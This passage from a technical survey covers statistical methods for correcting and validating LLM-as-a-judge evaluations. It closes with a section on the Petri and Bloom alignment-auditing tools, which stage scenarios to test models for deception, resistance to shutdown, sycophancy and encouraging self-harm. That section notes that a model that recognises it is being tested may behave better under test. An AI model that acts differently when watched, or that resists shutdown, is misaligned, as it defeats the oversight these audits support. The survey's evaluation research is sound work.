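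The scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 on 288 answers. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that deserve the flag with the share of answers deserving a flag that get one, and its maximum is 1. But the rate of false alarms varied by prompt from 3% to 33%. Each prompt had 48 answers, so some of that range is probably chance.

Crayton then checked 300 matched pairs of answers. A follow-up prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points over a neutral one according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to a second language model, which served as the reference. The smaller increase could have been zero. Correcting each prompt's score using the scorer's error rates on that prompt didn't help, because there were so few labels. For another pair of prompts, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. No people labelled the answers,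 so these figures compare the scorer with another model, not with the truth.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) has the judge grade all of a target's answers and people grade a random sample of them. The average gap between the human and judge labels on the sample then corrects the judged pass rate:

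estimate = judged pass rate + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

In the opening example, the judge passes 70% of the weaker model's answers. If people pass 50% of the sampled answers and the judge passes 70% of them, the correction is −20 points, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 50%.

The correction is specific to that target. For the stronger model it would be −6 points, since the judge passes 66% of its answers and 60% are correct. Even if the judge had the same error rates for both models, the correction for the weaker model would be −10 points, because it has more incorrect answers for the judge to wrongly pass. PPI therefore needs human labels for each target.

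PPI++ is a refinement that relies on the judge only as far as the judge is informative:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judged pass rate on the other answers − judged pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 52% of a sample of the weaker model's answers, and the judge passes 73% of that sample but only 70% of the model's other answers. This suggests the sample was slightly too easy, so with λ at 0.48, PPI++ lowers the human figure by 0.48 × 3 points, to 50.6%. Setting λ to 1 would give almost the same result as plain PPI, and setting it to 0 would ignore the judge.

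When the judge grades many more answers than people do, the best λ is close to

J × true accuracy × (1 − true accuracy) / [judged pass rate × (1 − judged pass rate)]

As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead becomes unstable, because it divides by J. With 200 human labels and a very large number of judge labels, the margin of error for the stronger model in the example would be about 5.3 points using PPI++, 6.8 using the human labels alone and 8.4 using Rogan–Gladen.

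Fiedler tested PPI++ with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and again with twice as many. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | PPI++, same number of labels | PPI++, twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |
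| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |

PPI++ did well in mathematics, and its intervals also contained the true difference in law and engineering. In biology it identified the better model but overestimated the lead, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true difference.

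The calibration questions seem to have been the main cause of the biology result, though Fiedler attributes it to poor judges. The reported error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. The judges were too weak to correct for an unrepresentative sample, so PPI++ largely reproduced what the human labels showed. All four estimates used the same 239 questions, so the three misses amount to one unlucky draw.

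### Can old labels serve a new model?

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the human labels come from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated. They prove that, given enough data, PPI then has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any useful but imperfect judge, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible.

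They checked this on votes from Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10% of each set. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. But each sample contained only 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give an interval of about 25 points. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for their verdicts to add much to the human votes.

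Lee and colleagues consider a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used for calibration and the data under test. In their case, the labels were collected earlier, from answers with a different share of correct ones. They show that this shift biases PPI but does not bias Rogan–Gladen as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose the developer in the opening example has labels only for the stronger model, whose true accuracy is 60%, and uses them to assess the weaker model, whose true accuracy is 50%.

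| Estimate for the weaker model (true accuracy 50%) | Same error rates | Specificity falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | 70% |
| PPI with the old labels | 54% | 64% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old labels | 50% | 67% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right in the first case, as Lee and colleagues say. In the second case both methods fail, and Rogan–Gladen is slightly worse. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses another model's labels, it is unbiased under equal error rates only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

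Lee and colleagues justify their assumption because developers use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers. Fiedler's biology results show that using the same judge and prompt is not enough, since Gemma and Qwen shared both. Lee and colleagues also accept that the assumption can fail if length or style affects the judge differently in the two sets. Chen and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

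To test whether the error rates are equal, the developer must collect labels for the new model, and those labels could be used directly in PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is therefore most useful when a judge's error rates have already proved stable across several similar models and only the models' accuracy changes. If the judge changes, people don't have to relabel the answers, because the new judge can grade the same calibration set.

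When comparing unfamiliar models, it is safer to have people label a random sample of each model's outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that the judge grade every output and people grade a random subsample. People can grade more of the kinds of output on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly, as long as the analysis corrects for the unequal chances of selection. The developer sets those chances, so the estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about the judge's errors. When Ameur and colleagues added a random human audit of this kind to their four-agent benchmark, the largest average error for any agent fell from 24.5 points to less than 0.3.

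### How many labels a judge can save

If every new target needs its own human labels, a judge is worth using only if it reduces their number. Dorner and colleagues proved how far it can. With people labelling a random sample and the judge labelling an unlimited number of answers, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels for that target. For correct-or-incorrect labels,

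ρ² = J² × true accuracy × (1 − true accuracy) / [judged pass rate × (1 − judged pass rate)]

In the opening example, ρ² is 0.385 for the stronger model, so 200 human labels are worth at most about 325. For the weaker model with a specificity of 0.5, they are worth at most 247. By the same formula, the largest gain in Fiedler's biology and mathematics tests is when Gemma 4 31B grades Qwen's mathematics, where the labels are worth about 1.9 times as many. When Mistral Large grades Gemma's biology answers, the gain is less than 1%.

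Their main theorem, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is correct, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

This limit applies even when the judge's agreement with people is high. Suppose a target answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the answers. If the judge catches 5 of the 10 wrong answers and fails 5 correct ones, each human label is worth only 1.25 labels used without the judge. If it catches all 10 and fails 10 correct ones, each label is worth 1.8. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with people on 90, but it would save no labels.

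Agreement is an equally weak guarantee of a correct ranking. If a developer knows only that the judge agrees with people on 90% of each model's answers, the judged pass rate could be 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for another. The ranking would then be certain to be correct only if the true pass rates differed by more than 20 points. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both.

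Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on two real benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. They increased somewhat when the judge could give a probability instead of a yes or no, and then slightly exceeded a factor of two for one moderately weaker model as well.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the maximum for PPI++ is a factor of four. This may apply when the judge has a reference solution or when a developer uses a very strong model to grade a small, cheap one.

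Reported gains are in line with these limits. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used PPI++ to estimate how many of a search engine's top results were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 300 others reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.45, as if people had labelled about 50 queries. The gain was smaller with 3,000 extra queries and disappeared with 60,000. This pattern is probably noise, since each result came from only 50 samples.

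Choosing which answers people label can reduce human labeling more than adding judge labels does. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses the common case of replacing a model with an updated version. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the question doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, people need to label only about a tenth as many questions.

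A judge can help choose which disagreements people label first. A biased judge can waste labels on the wrong questions, but it cannot invalidate the result as long as the developer decides whether to label each answer before seeing its human label and gives every disagreement some minimum chance of selection.

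## Changing the judge and checking whether the ranking holds

A developer without human labels can repeat a comparison using another company's judge, and trust the result more if both judges prefer the same model. The preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how well this check works.

### Replication across providers

Han and Kim took 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena in which a visitor had chosen one of two answers. The battles covered 33 pairings of nine models from 2025, with about 120 battles per pairing. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared each pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

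The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that two pairs are reversed, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means fifteen.

They also looked at conclusions about single pairs of models. They counted a result as a conclusion if one model's win rate differed from 50% by more than 1.96 standard errors. The human votes gave a conclusion for 23 of the 33 pairs, and the last two columns cover those 23.

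| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with human ranking | Conclusions reached | Conclusions that matched the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

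The median tau between the judges' rankings of the models and people's rankings was 0.67. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, expecting the judges to disagree often with individual votes but still rank the models much as people did. The study left out battles that voters had called a tie, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement. This makes the kappas look worse than they should, but it doesn't explain why the rankings agreed less than predicted.

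Han and Kim counted a conclusion as replicated if two judges from different providers reached it. They tested this with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, replicated conclusions matched the human votes 90% of the time, compared with 80% for single-judge conclusions.

The whole gain came from checks that involved Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right about the same 22 pairs and wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other achieved nothing. When Luna was one of the two judges, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 comparisons ended without an answer. A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but many conclusions are lost. Agreement between two judges doesn't prove that either is good, because they may share a mistake.

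This result depends on one judge, which ran with its reasoning switched off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing part of the results, citing logistical reasons.

The five-judge majority did better than Opus, Sonnet or Luna and worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite. A panel helps protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from choosing a poor one, but its members' errors overlap. On battles where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, that would have happened only 3.5% of the time. Some of this overlap must come from the voters, because when a voter picks the worse answer, every judge that picks the better one is counted as wrong. Han and Kim describe a September analysis by Arena, which found that even when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the voter agreed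 only 60.6% of the time.

Extra judges soon add little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging K judges reduces noise only as much as averaging K / (1 + (K − 1)r) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges reduce noise about as much as two independent ones.

### How many verdicts a pair needs

The number of verdicts a comparison needs depends mostly on how close the two models are. For the majority to favour the right model 95% of the time, the number is roughly

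2.7 × w(1 − w) / (w − 0.5)²

where w is the better model's true win rate. A win rate of two thirds needs about 22 verdicts, 60% needs 65, 55% needs 270 and 51% needs about 6,800.

Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needs to reproduce the voters' choice, using the 23 pairs in which voters had preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. They drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles and counted how often each sample favoured the model that voters preferred. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, samples of 25 were enough to reach 95% agreement on 22 of the pairs, while the human votes needed samples of 50 or 100 on eight. Sonnet did not reach 95% at any sample size on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

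More verdicts would not necessarily help these three. Suppose voters prefer model A 60% of the time but the judge prefers it only 45% of the time. With 25 verdicts, there is about a 30% chance that most of them favour A. With 400, the chance falls to 2%, so the developer would almost always get the wrong ranking and be confident in it. So 25 verdicts per pair, or 50 calls to the judge, is reasonable only if the judge is known to agree with people on the task. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find such a judge instead of collecting more verdicts.

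They say Haiku and Flash-Lite performed well because the judges' verdicts are less noisy than individual votes. Their figures on favouritism suggest another reason. The table shows how much more or less credit each judge gave a provider's models than voters did, in percentage points. The providers are in the order of the human ranking, in which Google and OpenAI had the top four models and Anthropic had the bottom three.

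| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

The two most successful judges were strongly biased towards the models that voters already preferred and against the rest, which widened the gaps between models and made the human ranking easier to detect. They may be responding to the same qualities as voters, but more strongly, or they may penalise Claude models' writing style. The results for these nine models don't distinguish the two explanations, because provider and rank coincide. If the second is right, both judges could fail on a set of models in which voters'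 favourite was a Claude model.

### Exaggerated gaps and favourite models

The same distinction is central to *JuStRank*, a larger study by Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024). They point out that a judge can be good at choosing between answers but bad at ranking the models that wrote them, or the reverse. The ranking depends on how the judge's errors are spread across the models.

Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on 55% of questions. A judge that is right only 60% of the time, whichever model's answer is better, prefers A on 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 51%, of questions, so it ranks the models correctly given thousands of questions. A judge that is right 90% of the time but always errs in B's favor prefers A on only 45% of questions and ranks B first.

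Gera and colleagues had 48 judges score answers by 63 models to 500 questions, then compared the resulting model rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Forty of the judges came from running ten language models with four prompt formats each. The other eight were reward models, trained to give an answer a single quality score. The best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, as high as GPT-4o's. Judges that did better at picking the right answer on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models.

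The prompt format mattered almost as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a score, as a number or as a label from "very bad" to "very good", usually produced better rankings than comparing each answer with one by a fixed GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o as the exception.

Some judges exaggerated the gaps between models, which Gera and colleagues call decisiveness. When voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This stretches a lead of about 1.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale to more than 2.2. The cause is unclear. Voters' different tastes pull human win rates towards 50%, but judges may also recognise strong models by superficial features. More decisive judges tended to produce better rankings (decisiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with tau), but the size of the leads they measure is unreliable.

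Favouritism had the opposite effect. After adjusting for each judge's decisiveness, the researchers took the difference between a model's win rate with the judge and the win rate that the human votes would predict, and averaged it over all the model's opponents. Judges for which this average varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (the correlation between variation and ranking quality was −0.56).

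Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 had a median rank of 38th among the judges, compared with 27th in the human ranking. Changing the judge is a poor test for such errors, because the next judge is likely to repeat them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports an extreme case from web search, where human assessors placed certain reference rankings above every search system based on a language model. The language-model judges completely reversed this order.

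### Whether close pairs explain the failures

Brocai and Becker offer a more reassuring explanation for low agreement. Their study of school texts showed that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They simulated judges that agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed mainly on close pairs recovered the ranking much better than those that disagreed mainly on distant ones. Low agreement with individual verdicts is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how well a judge ranks.

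Han and Kim's results partly support this. Opus gave the most consistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places (89%, against 83% for Haiku), but Haiku's ranking was much closer to the human one.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. Each column of the table is one judge.

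| Graded model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

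Three different models came first, depending on the judge. But the four judges other than Qwen, the weakest model, all ranked Llama fourth and Qwen last. They disagreed only about the order of the top three, whose averages are within 0.14 points of one another.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated therapy conversations scored from 1 to 5. Claude ranked first with an average of 4.43, and GPT-5.2 ranked second with 3.93. Four of the five judges ranked all the models in the same order, while the fifth, Qwen, put a different model first.

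But a small gap doesn't always make a ranking unstable. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini on MindEval by an average of only 0.09 points, and all five judges agreed on that order. For a ranking to be unstable, the gap has to be small relative to the judges' favouritism. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 gave itself a lead of 0.47 over Gemini, while the other four judges put Gemini ahead by an average of 0.16.

Brocai and Becker's argument can account for inconsistent judging in Han and Kim's results, but not for favouritism. Voters had a clear preference on all 23 pairs, yet Luna got half of its conclusions wrong. Most of these pairs may count as close by Brocai and Becker's standard, since a 60% win rate is a lead of only 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. But errors on close pairs are harmless only if they go both ways and average out. Luna gave Anthropic's models extra credit in one pairing after another, so the bias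 accumulated. Brocai and Becker ranked separate texts by human writers, so a judge had no opportunity to favour one model across hundreds of answers.

It also doesn't help when nearly all the pairs are close. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, studied 16 models so evenly matched that the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. They collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 professionals and gave the same pairs to three judges, with three versions of the prompt. The rank correlations between the judges and the professionals ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the prompt and the kind of idea.

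Even a perfect judge would have fallen short of 1 there. Most win rates were between 45% and 55%, and each model's human win rate had a margin of error of almost five points if the votes were split evenly among the three kinds of idea. By contrast, *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 models judge one another, reports correlations with human judgments of up to 97%. With that many models, many pairs are probably easy to rank, so the figure is only weak evidence that the judges can correctly order models close together in the ranking.

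### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose a way to reduce dependence on one judge without paying for more calls. They begin by splitting each score into five parts:

score = target's average over the whole panel + question effect + answer effect + judge's offset + residual

The answer effect covers differences between a model's repeated attempts at the same question. The offset is measured against the panel's average, not against a human standard, and can differ from one target to another. If n questions each have m answers, and K judges from a panel of P grade every answer, the variance of the target's benchmark score is

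question variance / n + answer variance / nm + residual variance / nmK + (judge variance / K) × (P − K) / (P − 1)

Adding questions and answers shrinks every term except the last, which comes from the choice of judge. For Qwen on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, the four terms are 0.019, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.947, so the choice of judge accounts for 96% of the variance. For every other target, it accounts for more than 94%.

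These shares describe the uncertainty of absolute scores, not of rankings, because shifting every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. The rankings changed because judges shifted some models' scores more than others. For example, Claude scored Qwen 1.14 points below the panel's average but GPT-5.2 only 0.23 points below it.

In CyclicJudge, five judges take turns. The developer shuffles the questions, then assigns the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2, and so on, returning to judge 1 after judge 5. With 80 questions, each judge grades 16 answers from each target. A target's five offsets sum to zero by definition, so they cancel in its average score when each judge grades the same number of answers. This takes 80 calls per target, the same as with one judge.

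The next table compares four ways to use five calls per question. The standard errors are for Qwen's score and are calculated from the study's variance estimates. They leave out the question effect, which is the same for all four. The last column shows how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 5,000 repeated samples.

| Method | Standard error | Different winner |
|---|---|---|
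| One judge grades five answers | 0.98 | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | 0.08 | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 0.08 | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation, one answer each | 0.07 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges, and rotation adds a smaller gain. With 50 calls per question, rotation produced a different winner 0.2% of the time, while a single judge still did so about half the time.

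The study has no human scores, so its standard is the panel itself. Rotation does not remove any bias that the whole panel shares, and Han and Kim found that a panel's majority vote can rank models less well than the panel's best member. Zhu and colleagues' panel also consists of the five models under test. Several of them favoured themselves, so a new model from outside the panel would lack that advantage. Rotation is suitable only for comparing average scores, because two individual answers may have had different judges.

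### Estimating the biases

Another option is to measure each judge's biases while comparing the targets. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, do this with a regression that predicts each score from the grader, the target and the combination of the two. A small example shows how it separates them:

| Grader | Target A | Target B | A minus B |
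|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The judge's severity is 1.5 points, because it scores that much lower than the human on average. It also puts A ahead of B by one point more than the human does, and that extra point is its affinity for A relative to B. If a second judge replaced the human, we could still see that the graders differ, but we couldn't tell which of them is biased.

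The full model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. It also treats scores as ordered categories, because the step from 9 to 10 may reflect a larger difference in quality than the step from 5 to 6. When there are many graders, the model can treat them as members of two groups, humans and judges. It then uses scores from the rest of the group to improve its estimates for graders with few scores, and it estimates the average difference between the groups.

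Differences in graders' severity can also explain low agreement. In one example, a standard agreement statistic was below zero, which normally suggests that the scores are useless. When the researchers removed each grader's estimated severity, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from constant differences in severity rather than noise. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how biased real judges are.

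Katoch and colleagues, in their psychometric framework of September 2026, applied a similar approach to MT-Bench. For pointwise scores they use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from research on human examiners:

log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = target's ability − question's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for k

A judge that is one unit stricter lowers the scores as much as a target that is one unit weaker. The model can separate these effects only if the judges grade overlapping sets of targets; if each target had its own judge, it could not separate them with any amount of data.

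For comparisons, they add a length term to their Bradley–Terry model, which also has terms for position and affinity. The estimated position effect was 0.165 in favour of the second answer, enough to turn an even match into a 54% win rate. This affected the ranking because Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B usually appeared first, so the position effect helped Claude-v1 and hurt LLaMA-13B. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a tau of 0.80, so they disagreed about one pair of models in ten.

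Katoch and colleagues did not show that the corrected ranking was closer to people's preferences, and they acknowledge that no one has yet validated this at scale. Affinity is the hardest term to trust. Chen, Wang and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Surface* that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, so they use a separate set of trusted judgments to account for quality.

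Other models try to learn which judges to trust without any human labels. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, divide the gap in strength between two items by a number σ for each judge:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((θA − θB)/σ))

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks models using 20 strong and weak judges, and gives each judge a σ, which is higher for judges that prefer the stronger model less consistently. If model A's strength exceeds model B's by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers A with a probability of 88%, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so with a probability of 62%. The method estimates the models' strengths and every judge's σ together, so judges with a lower σ have more influence on the ranking. It beat simple averaging on standard datasets of generated text. But σ doesn't account for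 favouritism. If most of the judges share a bias, the ranking will include it, and an unbiased judge that disagrees will look unreliable.

A judge that treats every target alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that such a judge's verdicts are enough to identify the ranking when it labels answers only right or wrong, but not when it uses three or more levels. Suppose bad, medium and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. Target A gives only medium answers, so its true average is 1.0, while target B gives 60% good and 40% bad answers, so its true average is 1.2. A judge that mistakes half of all medium answers for good ones, whichever target wrote them, gives A 1.5 and B 1.2, which reverses the ranking.

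## Petri and Bloom: scoring models for misaligned behaviour

An alignment audit tests whether a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. Another language model usually makes up the situation as it goes along, so each tested model has a different conversation, whereas in most of the earlier cases every model answered the same questions. A judge then scores the transcript, and the score depends on both the judge and the model that staged the conversation.

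### How an audit produces a score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

An audit starts from a seed, a short written instruction to the auditor, the model that stages the scenario. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor must play a user who is at the start of a manic episode and wants support for irrational plans. The auditor writes a system prompt for the target, the model being tested, and an opening message, perhaps from someone who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. The two models then exchange messages for up to 30 turns by default. The auditor can also invent tools and make up their results. If the target refuses,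 the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer approach, and the target keeps no memory of the abandoned attempt.

The judge reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned attempts, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension. Petri has 38 built-in dimensions and more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A typical result for the manic-episode seed is 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for evaluation awareness (the target's recognition that someone is testing it).

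*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool that measures a single behaviour in more depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, and language models analyse the description, write scenarios, play them out with the target and score each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Different settings produce different scenarios, so Meridian Labs, in *Petri Bloom*, asks users to cite the full configuration with any result.

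### Why Petri's scores are mainly relative

Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users who compare runs to "focus on dimension deltas rather than absolute scores", where a delta is the difference between two runs' scores on the same dimension. Its stated reason is that judges are imperfectly calibrated but reasonably consistent within one rubric. Meridian Labs offers no measurements to support this.

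Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that, even with a perfect judge, a target's average score would depend on how many seeds give it a chance to misbehave, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If target A scores 6 and target B scores 4 on seeds that invite sycophancy, and both score 1 on all the others, the gap between their averages shrinks as the share of seeds that invite sycophancy falls.

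| Scenarios that invite sycophancy | Average, A | Average, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The mix of scenarios changes both the targets' average scores and the difference between them. The order stays the same only because A is worse wherever the two targets differ. If A were more sycophantic about health and B about business plans, which target looked worse would depend on the mix. A difference is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of seeds. Petri had 111 seeds in the first published comparison and 181 in January 2026, so averages from the two sets are not comparable.

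Evidence on the judge's own offset is mixed. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of methods for drawing out harmful behaviour, used Bloom to measure a small model's encouragement of self-harm. When Gemma 4 generated the scenarios, the measured level was 99.5% with Gemma as judge and 96.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. When Sonnet generated them, the figures were 97.7% and 89.6%. Sonnet was the stricter judge both times, by 3.5 points and 8.1 points respectively. An offset that varies with the conversations will not cancel completely when scores from different conversations are compared.

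Meridian Labs says its advice applies only if the rubric and the judge stay the same. A developer who rewords a dimension has to rerun both sides of the comparison. The judge must stay fixed because new versions can be harsher or more lenient.

The other condition is that the audits must not have failed. Petri's judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs recommends dropping or rerunning audits that score badly. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports one such failure among 20 sycophancy audits of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor wrote its commands as plain text, which left nothing for the judges to review, and the target received the lowest possible score, as if it had behaved perfectly. Without that audit, the target's average would have been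 7.74 instead of 7.40.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. In Petri's first published comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly better overall score than GPT-5, but Anthropic noted that Sonnet's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the result. If one target recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, its advantage may disappear in normal use. Dropping the affected transcripts only partly solves the problem, because the two targets are then scored on different sets of scenarios.

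### Bloom's scores against human labels

To check Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.74 to 0.93 and 0.57 to 0.86. The researchers had refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised the models' correlations.

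The correlations show that Opus ranked the transcripts in much the same order as people did. They do not validate the cut-off of 7, because adding a point to every Opus score would leave the correlations unchanged but make every 6 meet the cut-off.

A second comparison is more informative about level. Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus and people agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. The high group starts at the cut-off, so this is some evidence that Opus recognises severe cases. But the researchers chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and, as with Huang and Zhou's research papers, a sample with many clear cases can make a cut-off look more reliable than it will be in use.

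When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores also varied most in scenarios with middling averages, because small differences in the conversation could change whether the target showed the behaviour. An elicitation rate can therefore depend heavily on the transcripts where the judge is least reliable. To validate the cut-off, people would need to label a random sample of transcripts for one behaviour and count how many the judge puts on the wrong side of 7, but forty transcripts provide only about three per behaviour.

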